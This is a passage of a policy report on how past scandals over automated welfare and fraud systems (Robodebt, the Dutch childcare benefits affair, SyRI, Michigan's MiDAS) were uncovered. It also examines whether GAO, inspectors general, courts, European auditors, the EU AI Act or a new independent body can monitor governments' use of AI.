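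Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party, kept asking the government for documents. Party discipline often discourages members from pressing a government that includes their own party, as Omtzigt did. From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published a series of reports that made the affair a national issue. The reporting and the questions in parliament reinforced each other, because each new document led to further questions.

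Dutch courts were slower than Australia's. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the harsh repayment rule for years and changed its position only in October 2019. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority used its access to the tax office's systems to establish that the office had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. It later fined the office 2.75 million euros.

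A Dutch parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed the tax office, ministers, the lawmakers who had written the rules and the judges who had upheld them. The government resigned in January 2021. The repayment rule had already changed by then, so the inquiry mainly affected who was held responsible and how people were compensated.

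### SyRI, a system challenged before anyone proved harm

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was another Dutch fraud detection system. It combined data from several public bodies, on subjects such as work, tax, housing and debt, and flagged people for possible investigation. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The privacy regulator criticised the draft rules in 2014, before the system had its full legal basis.

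A coalition of civil liberties groups and a trade union sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could use the information to avoid detection. The court said that neither it nor the public could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal.

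Dutch law let associations sue on behalf of a general interest, and the judges could treat SyRI's secrecy as part of the legal fault, so the groups did not have to find someone the system had wrongly accused. In Australia, by contrast, the government could weaken a test case by changing one person's debt.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system, MiDAS, in October 2013. One of its methods, similar to Robodebt's, spread a worker's earnings over three months and treated any difference from the weekly reports as possible fraud. MiDAS then sent an online questionnaire, often to an account that the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer in time, the system could make a finding of fraud without any official reading the file. The state could then demand repayment of the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of four times that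 amount, and take money from wages and tax refunds.

Claimants challenged individual decisions, and their lawyers began to see the same pattern. A group of claimants and organisations sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. Under pressure from the lawsuit and federal officials, it reviewed 22,427 automated findings and acknowledged that 93 per cent were wrong.

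A wider review completed in 2017 covered 62,784 fraud findings. Of the 40,195 that the software made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. The error rate was 44 per cent for the 22,589 in which a person took some part. Human involvement may have reduced mistakes, though the two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases. Either way, an official's participation gave people little protection against false accusations.

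The agency had from the start the files it needed to calculate these rates. Claimants and their lawyers could see only the cases that reached them, so they could suspect a general fault but not measure it.

### How long detection took

The start dates in the table are approximate for the Netherlands, because the strict repayment rule predated the risk model.

| System | Harm began | First known warning | Change came | Time | What forced the change |
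|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 | 2014, from government lawyers before the launch | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | Claimants' court cases, which prompted new legal advice |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | About 2013 | By 2014, from parents and their lawyer | October 2019 | About 6 years | Pressure from MPs, journalists and the Ombudsman, then a change in court rulings |
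| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014, when the rules took effect, though nobody established harm to an individual | 2014, from the privacy regulator | February 2020 | Over 5 years | A lawsuit by civil society groups |
| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | April 2015 at the latest, in a federal lawsuit | Second half of 2015 | About 2 years | Claimants' lawyers and federal pressure |

Outside bodies forced the change in every row, but this does not show that internal checks never work. Suppose governments build 100 faulty systems, their own reviewers stop 90 before the public notices, and outsiders discover the other ten. A list of scandals would include only the ten that outsiders found.

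Such a list misses cases like Amsterdam's. The city built a model to flag welfare applications for investigation and tested it in a pilot in 2023. It ended the pilot when the results were still biased, before the model entered regular use. The public knows the details largely because the city gave journalists access to the project. Researchers would need records of many cancelled pilots to estimate how often pilots end this way.

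The scandals are better evidence of what goes wrong after an internal warning. Lawyers and frontline staff in Australia, and a lawyer in the Dutch tax office, recognised serious faults, but their superiors could ignore their warnings. Moving such reviewers elsewhere might have protected them from pressure, but they would have lost daily contact with the files. Taylor could recognise the problem because she worked on cases herself, and an office that gives that work to software may have nobody in her position.

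Access to information mattered most when a body was willing to draw a conclusion from it and could make the department act. Carney needed only one file to reach his conclusion, while the Ombudsman had the legal advice but accepted a false explanation of it. The Dutch privacy regulator could inspect systems that parents could not see, and the Royal Commission could compel officials to answer questions, but both reported after the main practice had ended.

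Failures of modern AI could be harder to expose in one respect. A claimant could disprove a Robodebt debt with a payslip and a calculator, but there is no such calculation to check when a language model assesses the credibility of a written statement. However, testers with access to a model can run thousands of invented cases through it, which nobody can do with the private judgement of thousands of officials.

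### Would the same bodies notice a loss without victims?

Complaints are good at revealing false debts because the victim receives a letter, knows roughly what she earned and wants her money back. An ombudsman can count similar complaints, a tribunal can examine the decision, and a journalist can tell the person's story. Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone receiving such a letter, because decisions could remain accurate and prompt.

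Suppose an office that decides 100,000 claims a year replaces most of its staff's judgement with AI. Wrong decisions fall from 5,000 to 1,000, but the share of claims that the remaining staff could decide without the software falls from 100 per cent to 10. Claimants would be better off, and complaints would probably fall. Someone would have to measure the staff's abilities as well as complaints to discover that the office could no longer easily take the work back.

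Complaint bodies might still detect part of the process. People may complain that no official can explain a decision or change it, even if the decision is correct, and an ombudsman who recorded these complaints separately could track the trend. Appeals might also show that officials had stopped overruling the software. The signs would be weakest where the service was most accurate, since few people would have reason to complain.

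Ombudsmen and auditors can also start inquiries without a complaint, as the Australian Ombudsman did in 2017. SyRI is the closer precedent, because associations challenged the secrecy of the whole system without presenting a victim. But they could rely on an established right to private life and a specific law that infringed it. No comparable right guarantees that a ministry will keep enough people who understand its work, and a court would struggle to decide which of many small, lawful software purchases had gone too far.

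## Can existing auditors, inspectors and courts examine the state's AI?

Auditors and inspectors general can open an inquiry before any victim complains, but they can do little without records. Between March 2025 and September 2026, GAO asked six US agencies what DOGE's staff could do inside their computer systems. Two agencies gave it no information on this, and the other four gave too little to answer the question.

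### GAO's audit of DOGE's access to data

The executive order that created DOGE required agency heads to give its central office prompt access to all their unclassified records and computer systems. Members of Congress feared that someone could leak or alter sensitive data, and asked GAO to investigate. GAO examined which systems the DOGE teams could access, whether the agencies applied their own security rules to those teams, and whether the teams followed them. It published the results in a report on 29 September 2026.

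The table combines GAO's findings with details from Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*.

| Agency | What it told GAO about access | What it showed about security | Reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Levels of access to eight systems | A privacy briefing for six team members, but security training for only four | Lawsuits or the nature of the information; "undue burden" |
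| Department of Education | Two of six members had access, at an unstated level | Signed rules of behaviour from five of six members | Lawsuits or the nature of the information |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Partial information | Training for two members; one background check under way, and another from 2017 with no confirmed result | Lawsuits or the nature of the information |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information | Nothing | GAO had no authority to act for a ranking member |
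| Small Business Administration | Nothing | Nothing | No response |
| Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | Nothing | Nothing | No response |

The four agencies that answered questions about access reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, which held personal information and managed contracts, grants, staff and finances. GAO could not determine whether team members could only read files or also change them. The CFPB and the SEC reported no security or privacy incidents involving their DOGE teams, but Congress has only the agencies' word for this. According to MeriTalk's *Agencies Failed to Provide Full Records on DOGE System Access*, GAO couldn't verify the reports because neither agency let it examine the systems that track incidents and users' activity.

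A ranking member is the most senior member of a committee's minority party, which in 2026 meant a Democrat. NOAA's objection has some basis in the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* and the section that follows it. GAO must evaluate a programme when a committee asks, and one member is not a committee. But GAO must also evaluate programmes on its own initiative, and every agency must give GAO the information it requires about the agency's activities. GAO has the better argument, because its right to the records doesn't depend on who first raised the question.

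The objection about lawsuits is more practical. In a related audit, the health department (HHS) gave GAO many documents but refused to provide screenshots or hold a walk-through meeting. According to Daily Herald's *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation*, a Democratic congressman wrote that HHS feared GAO might receive something different from what the department had produced in court. Any lawyer would worry about that. GAO replied that it could protect the material, and the law does hold its staff to the same confidentiality rules and penalties as the agency's own staff. But the law also doesn't authorise anyone to withhold information from Congress, so an agency can't be sure that its records will stay with the auditors. Still, an auditor ought to find any mismatch between an agency's screenshots and its account in court.

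### How far the findings apply to AI

GAO audited access to data, not the use of AI. The audit doesn't show whether DOGE fed any agency's data to a model, and a refusal to answer isn't evidence of misuse. But anyone auditing an AI tool would need the same kinds of records. To check software that scores benefit claims, an auditor has to know which data it reads, who can change its settings and what its logs record. The auditor would also need other material, including the model's instructions and a sample of case files.

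Access has become uneven at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). ProPublica obtained the code of the DOGE tool that marked VA contracts as "munchable". The Government Accountability Office has a legal right to the VA's records, but it could not get a list of the systems that DOGE's staff could use.

HUD has come closest to blocking an audit of AI. It did not respond to GAO's requests when GAO studied the effects of HUD's staff cuts from April 2025 to September 2026. GAO instead turned to 20 outside organisations that work with HUD, and almost all described reduced services or delays. According to FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (2026), HUD is introducing a Palantir platform that uses AI to manage grants, and an AI tool to review every spending choice that grant recipients make. GAO concluded that it was too soon to judge such projects, and that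 Congress would have little information about them without HUD's cooperation.

Agencies may be more open about ordinary AI than about DOGE and the staff cuts, which are among the administration's most disputed projects. GAO got figures on generative AI from 11 agencies for its 2025 study, and the tax agency gave it a count of its AI uses. In NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026), GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, said that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". GAO does not count how many of its audits run into refusals, so outsiders can't check her estimate. She and other GAO officials also said that agencies resisted under earlier presidents. In 2024 GAO complained that the Biden administration's Education Department regularly delayed giving it information.

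The refusals have become more frequent, though. At a staff meeting in May 2026, GAO's leaders named five especially uncooperative bodies: OMB, HUD, Education, the Commerce Department and the Small Business Administration. OMB's refusals matter particularly for AI because it collects the agencies' reports on their AI. If it won't cooperate with GAO, auditors have to gather the same information from dozens of agencies, some of which may not answer either.

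GAO produces better evidence when agencies give it access. In *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (April 2026), GAO found that a DOGE employee had access to three payment systems although the Treasury bureau that runs them had not fully applied its own controls, and that a team member failed to secure some information as a result. GAO made six recommendations, and the bureau had carried out none of them by September.

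In another audit, GAO found no evidence that from 16 April to 25 July 2025 DOGE staff entered the systems of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. But a whistleblower had told Congress on 14 April about alleged intrusions that began in March. The audit doesn't address the whistleblower's main claim because GAO left those earlier weeks to the board's inspector general, who was already investigating.

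### Can GAO force an agency to open its records?

The law gives GAO a way to go to court:

1. GAO's head, the comptroller general, sends a written request to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to respond and must describe and justify anything withheld.
2. If GAO still can't inspect the record, it may file a report with the president, OMB's director, the attorney general, the agency and Congress.
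3. After another 20 days, GAO may sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can punish an official who disobeys its order.

GAO could therefore sue about six weeks after its first formal letter. But the president or OMB's director can block the suit by certifying, during the second 20-day period, that certain exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act would cover the record and that disclosure would substantially harm the government's operations. They must explain their reasons in full and can't delegate the decision.

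One of those exemptions protects internal deliberations, and HUD used it to withhold the instructions for SweetREX. So in a dispute over a similar tool, OMB's director could stop GAO from suing for the tool's instructions, even though his office has to speed up agencies' use of AI. He would have to sign the decision and defend it before Congress, which might deter him when the grounds for withholding are weak.

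GAO has sued an official for records only once. It sent a demand letter in July 2001 for information about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy policy task force and sued in February 2002, according to *Walker v Cheney*, a congressional research paper copied on LegiStorm. The letter was one of 32 that GAO had sent since 1980, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, so GAO had ended all the earlier disputes without a lawsuit. Cheney's side argued that a committee majority or a chairman had to make the request, much as NOAA argued a quarter of a century later.

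GAO lost because the district court held that the comptroller general had not suffered the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue. The court never decided whether Cheney had to hand over the records. GAO (2003) called the decision wrong but didn't appeal, because the case would have taken several more years. It complained that private citizens now had more power to enforce their right to government information than Congress's auditor.

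In 2017 Congress strengthened the law by expressly authorising GAO to bring such suits and requiring courts to recognise that authority. The change should help, but a judge could still hold that the Constitution requires GAO to show an injury, regardless of the statute. GAO also stated in 2003 that it would not have sued Cheney without a written request from a full Senate committee. The requests for the DOGE audit came from ranking members and five other Democrats, so under that practice GAO would not have sued.

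GAO prefers bargaining with agencies to suing them. In May 2026 its leaders advised staff to consider narrowing their requests, keep track of missed deadlines, and bring in supervisors or members of Congress. Bargaining preserves relations with agencies that GAO will audit again, but an agency that expects no lawsuit loses little by delaying. GAO has also repeatedly found that the administration broke the law by withholding money that Congress had approved, but according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To 'Ram Through' His Ally* (2026), it has not sued over any of those findings.

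Two changes could soon alter GAO's position in opposite directions. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so the members who asked for the DOGE audit could make new requests as committee chairs and issue subpoenas. President Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, the OMB official who suggested that AI could help keep agencies' work in line with presidential intent, to lead GAO for the next 15 years.

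A Senate committee voted 8 to 7 on 1 December 2026 to approve Ueland, Trump's pick to lead the Government Accountability Office (GAO), according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). The full Senate had yet to vote. Federal law provides for a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders to recommend candidates, but Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said it never met. In a letter, 540 former GAO employees asked senators to restore the usual selection process.

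Ueland promised at his hearing not to be a "lackey" and to take legal advice on when to step aside. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* reports that the Republican senator James Lankford thought the White House seemed to have followed the letter of the law, though he was less sure about its spirit. Ueland's knowledge of OMB could help auditors decide which records to request, but he would also decide whether to audit or sue the office he helped to manage. A comptroller general who stepped aside from every audit touching OMB would miss most of GAO's work on federal AI.

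### The state of the inspectors general

An inspector general has a legal right to all of their agency's records, so in principle the office can examine an AI tool without the long negotiations GAO has had. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law required. Eight of them sued, including those at VA and HHS, two of the departments that report the most AI use.

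In September 2025 federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She did not reinstate the eight inspectors, because the president could have sent the notice and lawfully dismissed them 30 days later. The procedure gives inspectors little protection, since a president who wants to remove one only has to wait a month and give reasons.

The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had lost 19 per cent of its staff since the end of 2024, according to an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). The 22 large agencies that GAO studied lost 11 per cent of theirs in roughly the same period, so the inspectors appear to have lost a larger share of their staff than the agencies they watch.

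The number of reports has fallen too, but this doesn't necessarily mean oversight is worse, since one deep investigation can be worth ten routine ones and the 43-day shutdown also held up work. Still, examining an AI tool takes people who understand both the software and the programme, and a smaller office will find it harder to spare them.

Some inspectors see an improvement. Government Executive quoted an acting inspector general who called this "the best time to be in the inspector general community" because of its focus on fraud. Inspectors also told the outlet that they were trying to prevent fraud rather than respond to it. Prevention is central to an inspector's job and cheaper than recovering money later.

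However, fraud inspectors mostly look for people who cheat the agency, such as a clinic that bills for patients it never saw. That priority would give them good reason to want the agency's fraud-detection software to flag more cases, and less reason to ask how many honest claimants it flags by mistake. An office with enough staff can do both, but after a 19 per cent cut its leaders have to choose.

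Inspectors general have already examined government AI. In January 2025 the inspector general for Homeland Security reported that the department had taken steps to govern its AI but needed to do more to ensure that staff used it appropriately. A year later, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track and resolve the risks of generative AI chat tools that its clinicians use with patients' information. Both reports covered the rules and systems around AI, which an inspector can assess from documents and interviews, but neither measured how often a tool was wrong or how often staff overruled it.

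VA's inspector general also uses AI in its own work. According to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026), the office uses Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant, to review inspection data, including interview transcripts, questionnaire responses and notes of what inspectors saw. Copilot Chat is one of the tools covered by the inspector general's warning.

This use could help a short-staffed office read evidence it would otherwise skim, but it also creates the same risk that the office found in the hospitals. If the assistant leaves a nurse's complaint out of its summary of 60 interviews, the inspector may never learn of it. The office could check for omissions by having a person read a sample of the transcripts in full, and it could publish how much the summaries missed. VA's hospitals could then use the same method.

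### Records requests and lawsuits

Much of what the public knows about DOGE's AI came from outsiders who asked for records or went to court. Democracy Forward obtained HUD's file on SweetREX through a Freedom of Information Act request. Anyone can make such a request without a congressional committee's support, and can sue an agency that refuses.

The agency makes the first decision about what to release, though, and the Act covers only records that already exist. A requester can ask for a tool's error rates but can't make the agency calculate them, whereas an auditor with access to the tool could test it.

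The Act may not cover DOGE's own files. The government has argued in court that DOGE's office in the White House is not an agency the Act covers. On 13 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a watchdog group's lawsuit for records about DOGE, according to Scripps News' *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records* (2026). If the justices accepted the government's view, outsiders could still request HUD's or VA's copies of DOGE's instructions and emails, but not records that only the White House office holds.

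Lawsuits can uncover more than requests, because a judge can order people to answer questions. In the case over the humanities grants, officials testified and the plaintiffs obtained the prompts that DOGE's staff had typed into ChatGPT. The court used this evidence in May 2026 to strike down the grant terminations.

The record in that case was unusually full. In most challenges to an agency's decision, judges look only at the file the agency compiled and seldom let plaintiffs question officials. If the agency leaves a model's output out of the file, the people affected may never learn that it played a part. Requiring agencies to include the prompt and output whenever AI helped make a decision would solve much of this problem with little extra work, since software can save both automatically.

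Oversight by the courts can also hinder auditors. The CFPB, the SEC and the Education Department all cited pending litigation or the nature of the information when they withheld material from GAO. In 2003, by contrast, GAO gave up its case against Cheney partly because private litigants were pursuing much of the same information, which it expected to receive if they won.

### Auditors in the Netherlands and Britain

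European auditors have also studied their governments' AI, and politicians have less control over who leads them.

| Body | Who chooses its leaders | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, United States | The president nominates one person for 15 years, and the Senate confirms | Inspect records and sue for them; recommend changes |
| National Audit Office, United Kingdom | The prime minister and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee agree on one person for 10 years, and the House of Commons approves | Inspect departments' documents; recommend changes |
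| Netherlands Court of Audit | The lower house of parliament proposes members, and the government appoints them until the age of 70 | Inspect ministries' records and systems; recommend changes |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, choose one person for five years from the Commission's shortlist | Inspect, give binding orders and impose fines |

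By tradition, the chair of Britain's Public Accounts Committee comes from the opposition, so a prime minister can't install an ally without a rival's consent. The American commission was meant to provide a similar check, but the president can nominate someone without its help if no one enforces the procedure.

The Netherlands Court of Audit has gone furthest in examining the systems themselves. In 2022 it audited nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies, including one the police used to predict where crimes would happen. It checked each against a published list of basic requirements on responsibility, data, privacy and security. Three met all the requirements, while the other six fell short and exposed the bodies using them to risks such as biased results or unauthorised access.

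In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey in which 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems, many of them still experiments. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. About 5 per cent of the 433 appeared in the country's public register of algorithms.

The survey covers the whole government but relies on what the organisations report about themselves, as the American inventory does. The examination verified how individual algorithms performed, but it covered only nine, which the auditors picked, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. In an American equivalent of the examination, GAO would examine nine of the 445 uses that agencies label high-impact, and perhaps nine of the 110 that they exempted.

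The Dutch Court of Audit already had a strong right of access during the childcare benefits scandal, but others exposed the affair first. An auditor has to choose which of hundreds of systems to examine, and complaints are often the best guide.

Britain's National Audit Office has concentrated on the use of AI across government as a whole. Its autumn 2023 survey found that 70 per cent of the public bodies that responded were piloting or planning uses of AI, about twice the share that had deployed any. The office has a legal right to departments' documents, and the most senior official in a department must answer for the office's findings before the Public Accounts Committee.

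The law also forbids the office to question the merits of a government's policy objectives. The office could examine whether an AI tool for drafting letters saves money, or whether a benefits agency can explain its decisions. If ministers decided as a matter of policy to have AI do most of a department's work, the office could report on how well they carried out the plan but not on whether they should have adopted it. The restriction keeps unelected auditors from challenging the policy choices of elected ministers. It also leaves members of parliament to debate how much work to delegate to AI, and they would need the auditors' facts to do so.

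### The EU's rules for public bodies

The EU's AI Act relies on legal duties as well as audits. It bans a few uses, including some kinds of social scoring, and those bans have applied to public bodies since 2 February 2025. Its most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps decide who receives public benefits, assesses asylum applications or evaluates evidence for the police.

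Under the EU's AI Act, a public body that wants to use a high-risk system will have to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights and enter it in an EU database. Police and migration authorities will register theirs in a section that the public can't see. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain the documents the Act requires for these systems. If the documents don't settle whether a system discriminates, these bodies can ask the authority that enforces the Act to organise a technical test.

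These powers can be used little so far because most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In its original form, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. Governments and companies had asked for more time because technical standards were late, which is a reasonable complaint since the rules depend on them. In the meantime, people affected by these systems have to rely on older laws, mainly those on data protection and discrimination.

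The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own AI, can fine an institution up to 1.5 million euros for a banned use and up to 750,000 euros for most other violations. Fines of that size would have little effect on the Commission, so the Supervisor's power to order an institution to stop matters more.

The Supervisor has used a similar power under data protection law. In March 2024 it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, a package of office software, broke the rules on personal data, and it ordered the Commission to suspend some transfers of data outside Europe. The Commission challenged the decision in court but also changed its arrangements with Microsoft, and in July 2025 the Supervisor concluded that it now complied. An outside body had examined software that a government bought from a large supplier, and both the government and the supplier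 changed their practices. The case concerned where data went and did not examine the software's decisions. It took more than four years from the start of the investigation in 2021.

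## Is a new independent monitor needed, and what would it have to do?

The European Data Protection Supervisor made the Commission change how it used Microsoft's software, but it was checking how the Commission handled personal data. No auditor in Washington, London or The Hague is permanently responsible for tracking how much judgement officials have handed to AI, or whether staff could still take the work back.

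People have proposed four ways to fill this gap. Agencies could monitor themselves under better rules. Existing auditors and regulators could take on the job with more money and power. Parliament or Congress could create a new body. Or the public could rely on elections, the press and the courts, which would require no new law.

### Better rules for self-monitoring

OMB's system is based on the idea that agencies can monitor themselves, and the White House has shown little interest in creating new regulators. Its 2026 proposals for AI legislation promote innovation "without new regulatory bodies", according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. That summary was machine-written, and no editor had yet reviewed it.

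The best argument for self-monitoring is speed. Staff who run a benefits tool can correct a fault on the day they find it, while an outside auditor may publish a report a year later. OMB could also improve the rules with a single memo telling agencies to publish how often officials overrule each tool and to give every tool a permanent identification number. These changes would fix much of what is wrong with the inventory. Governments also sometimes stop their own systems, as Amsterdam did with its welfare pilot.

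The administration has asked AI companies for more than it asks of its own agencies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

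- controls inside the company that track what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The accord doesn't cover the government's own use of AI. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, and all its duties fall on companies that develop the most advanced models, not on agencies that use them.

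The comparison is still useful. OMB's rules include rough counterparts of the two inner layers, since agencies must apply safeguards and have someone outside the project review the impact assessment. The rules don't require an outside evaluator or an independent committee, but OMB could add both without waiting for Congress. Evaluators under the accord might be timid, because each company hires its own and nobody has set a common test. An agency that hired its own evaluator would have the same influence over it as a company does.

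Better rules also can't make an agency act on bad news. Before Robodebt started, Australian officials had legal advice against it and calculations showing its flaws, but nobody had the power to make them act on this.

### Stronger auditors and regulators

Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that he did not support a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles, balanced against their duties to support growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Many regulators say they mainly need more resources. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have remits touching on AI, and that they asked a parliamentary committee in February 2026 for more money and closer cooperation. The data protection regulator told the same inquiry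 that the problems AI poses for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in government, looked at public-sector AI. It concluded in 2020 that Britain didn't need a specific AI regulator and that all regulators should adapt to AI, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*.

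The case for strengthening existing bodies is especially strong for auditors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) already has offices, cleared staff and a legal right to records, which a new body would need years to acquire. Congress could end the Office of Management and Budget director's power to block GAO lawsuits, pay for more specialists and require inspectors general to test a sample of AI tools every year.

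A monitor would need substantial funding. If GAO examined nine tools a year, as many as the Dutch auditors covered in 2022, it would take about 49 years to examine the 445 uses that US agencies label high-impact. Examining each use once every five years would mean covering 89 a year.

Auditors also choose their subjects, and they tend to choose ones that involve a scandal or a large bill. They are less likely to examine an office that is slowly losing the ability to work without its software, because that causes neither.

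### A new body

*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, makes the most direct proposal for a new watchdog over government AI. It calls for an authority that is independent of government and industry and accountable to Parliament. The authority could prevent a public body from deploying a tool, enforce audits and oversee purchases of AI. Each approval would cover one stated use, so a department that wanted to use a letter-sorting tool to spot fraud would have to apply again. Approvals for tools that pose a high risk to human rights would expire after a set time.

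Mackenzie-Gray Scott doesn't trust the government to oversee itself, particularly because of its ties to suppliers. British public bodies hold more than 1,500 AI contracts with a reported value of £3.35 billion. He also thinks courts are too strained to do the job and poorly placed to deal with systemic faults. *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, a submission by the European civil society group ECNL, also recommends an independent agency covering both the public and private sectors.

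In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, backed the proposal by calling for a single AI oversight body established by law. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the body would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, order unacceptable systems off the market and punish breaches of its codes. It could also order a remedy for an individual, who would not have to pay for a lawsuit.

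The committee's plan would probably cover the government's own use of AI, but only by implication. Its law would apply across all sectors and place duties on those who deploy AI, which should include a benefits office. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, does not single out government departments, and it describes the new body's task as holding "AI providers" to account. The committee is concerned with harm to individuals, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A department that made fair and accurate decisions but no longer employed anyone who understood them would seem to break none of the proposed rules.

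The government has not taken up the idea. Its reply was due by 14 November (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*), and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives another reason for a dedicated body, one that the British proposals mostly leave out. They expect losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce each other. A hundred government agencies could also each make a sensible purchase of AI and together leave citizens with little say, while a regulator for health or banking would see only its own part. Hannah Perry of the think tank Demos raises a similar concern in Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*, warning that AI could act as a "centralising force" that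 risks "removing and disempowering the public" from decisions. She wants any British law to include a forum in which ordinary people can influence digital rights.

### Voters, journalists and courts

A government can abolish a monitor more easily than it can abolish every newspaper, opposition party and claimant's lawyer. In all four of the earlier scandals, outsiders forced the change. Advocacy groups in Washington already apply this kind of outside pressure through records requests and lawsuits. Elected politicians also have a better claim than any expert to decide how a state should work.

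Inexpensive changes could make this route more effective, such as saving the prompts used in each decision and letting associations challenge a whole system, as they did in the SyRI case.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott objects that this leaves the public to find and challenge errors. A letter telling a claimant that software assessed her file, with a link to more information, does little for her if she can't afford to act on it. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, reports a United Nations working group's similar finding that the bodies that offer people a remedy lack resources and enforcement power. Robodebt lasted more than four years even though it had hundreds of thousands of victims.

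Voters can't punish or reward a government for how much it delegates to AI if nobody publishes the figures. Elections and lawsuits therefore work better with a monitor, and the practical question is whether an existing body is independent enough to be one.

### A checklist for independence

An independent monitor of government AI would need to meet six requirements:

1. No official whose offices it observes can appoint or dismiss its head alone.
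2. The agencies it observes can't cut its budget.
3. It can inspect systems, logs and case files, and a court will quickly enforce that right.
4. It must publish its findings on a fixed timetable, with or without the agency's agreement.
5. It employs people who can test a model themselves.
6. Its mandate covers people's influence over decisions as well as the harm that decisions do.

| Requirement | GAO | Inspector general in a US agency | European Data Protection Supervisor |
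|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Partly: a 15-year term, but the president nominates | No: the president can dismiss most of them after 30 days' notice | Mostly: Parliament and the Council choose from the Commission's list, and only the EU's top court can dismiss |
| Protected budget | Mostly: Congress decides | Partly: a separate sum within the agency's budget | Mostly: its own heading in the EU budget |
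| Enforceable access | Partly: it can sue, but the president or OMB's director can block the suit | Yes, in law | Yes, with binding orders and fines |
| Duty to publish | Mostly: it reports to Congress and normally publishes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical staff | Partly: specialists who serve the whole government | Partly: many offices have shrunk | Partly: a small staff |
| Mandate covering influence | No standing duty, though it may choose the subject | No: mainly fraud, waste and efficiency | No: compliance with the law |

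Adding up the scores would be misleading, because one weakness can undo several strengths. For example, an inspector general has the best access in Washington but can lose the job for using it.

None of the three bodies has a duty to track people's influence over decisions, but a legislature could add such a duty with a paragraph in an existing law. The case for a new task is therefore much stronger than the case for a new organisation. In Britain, Parliament could require the National Audit Office to publish figures on delegation every year. The office is not allowed to question the merits of a policy, but it could count how often officials overrule a tool without doing so.

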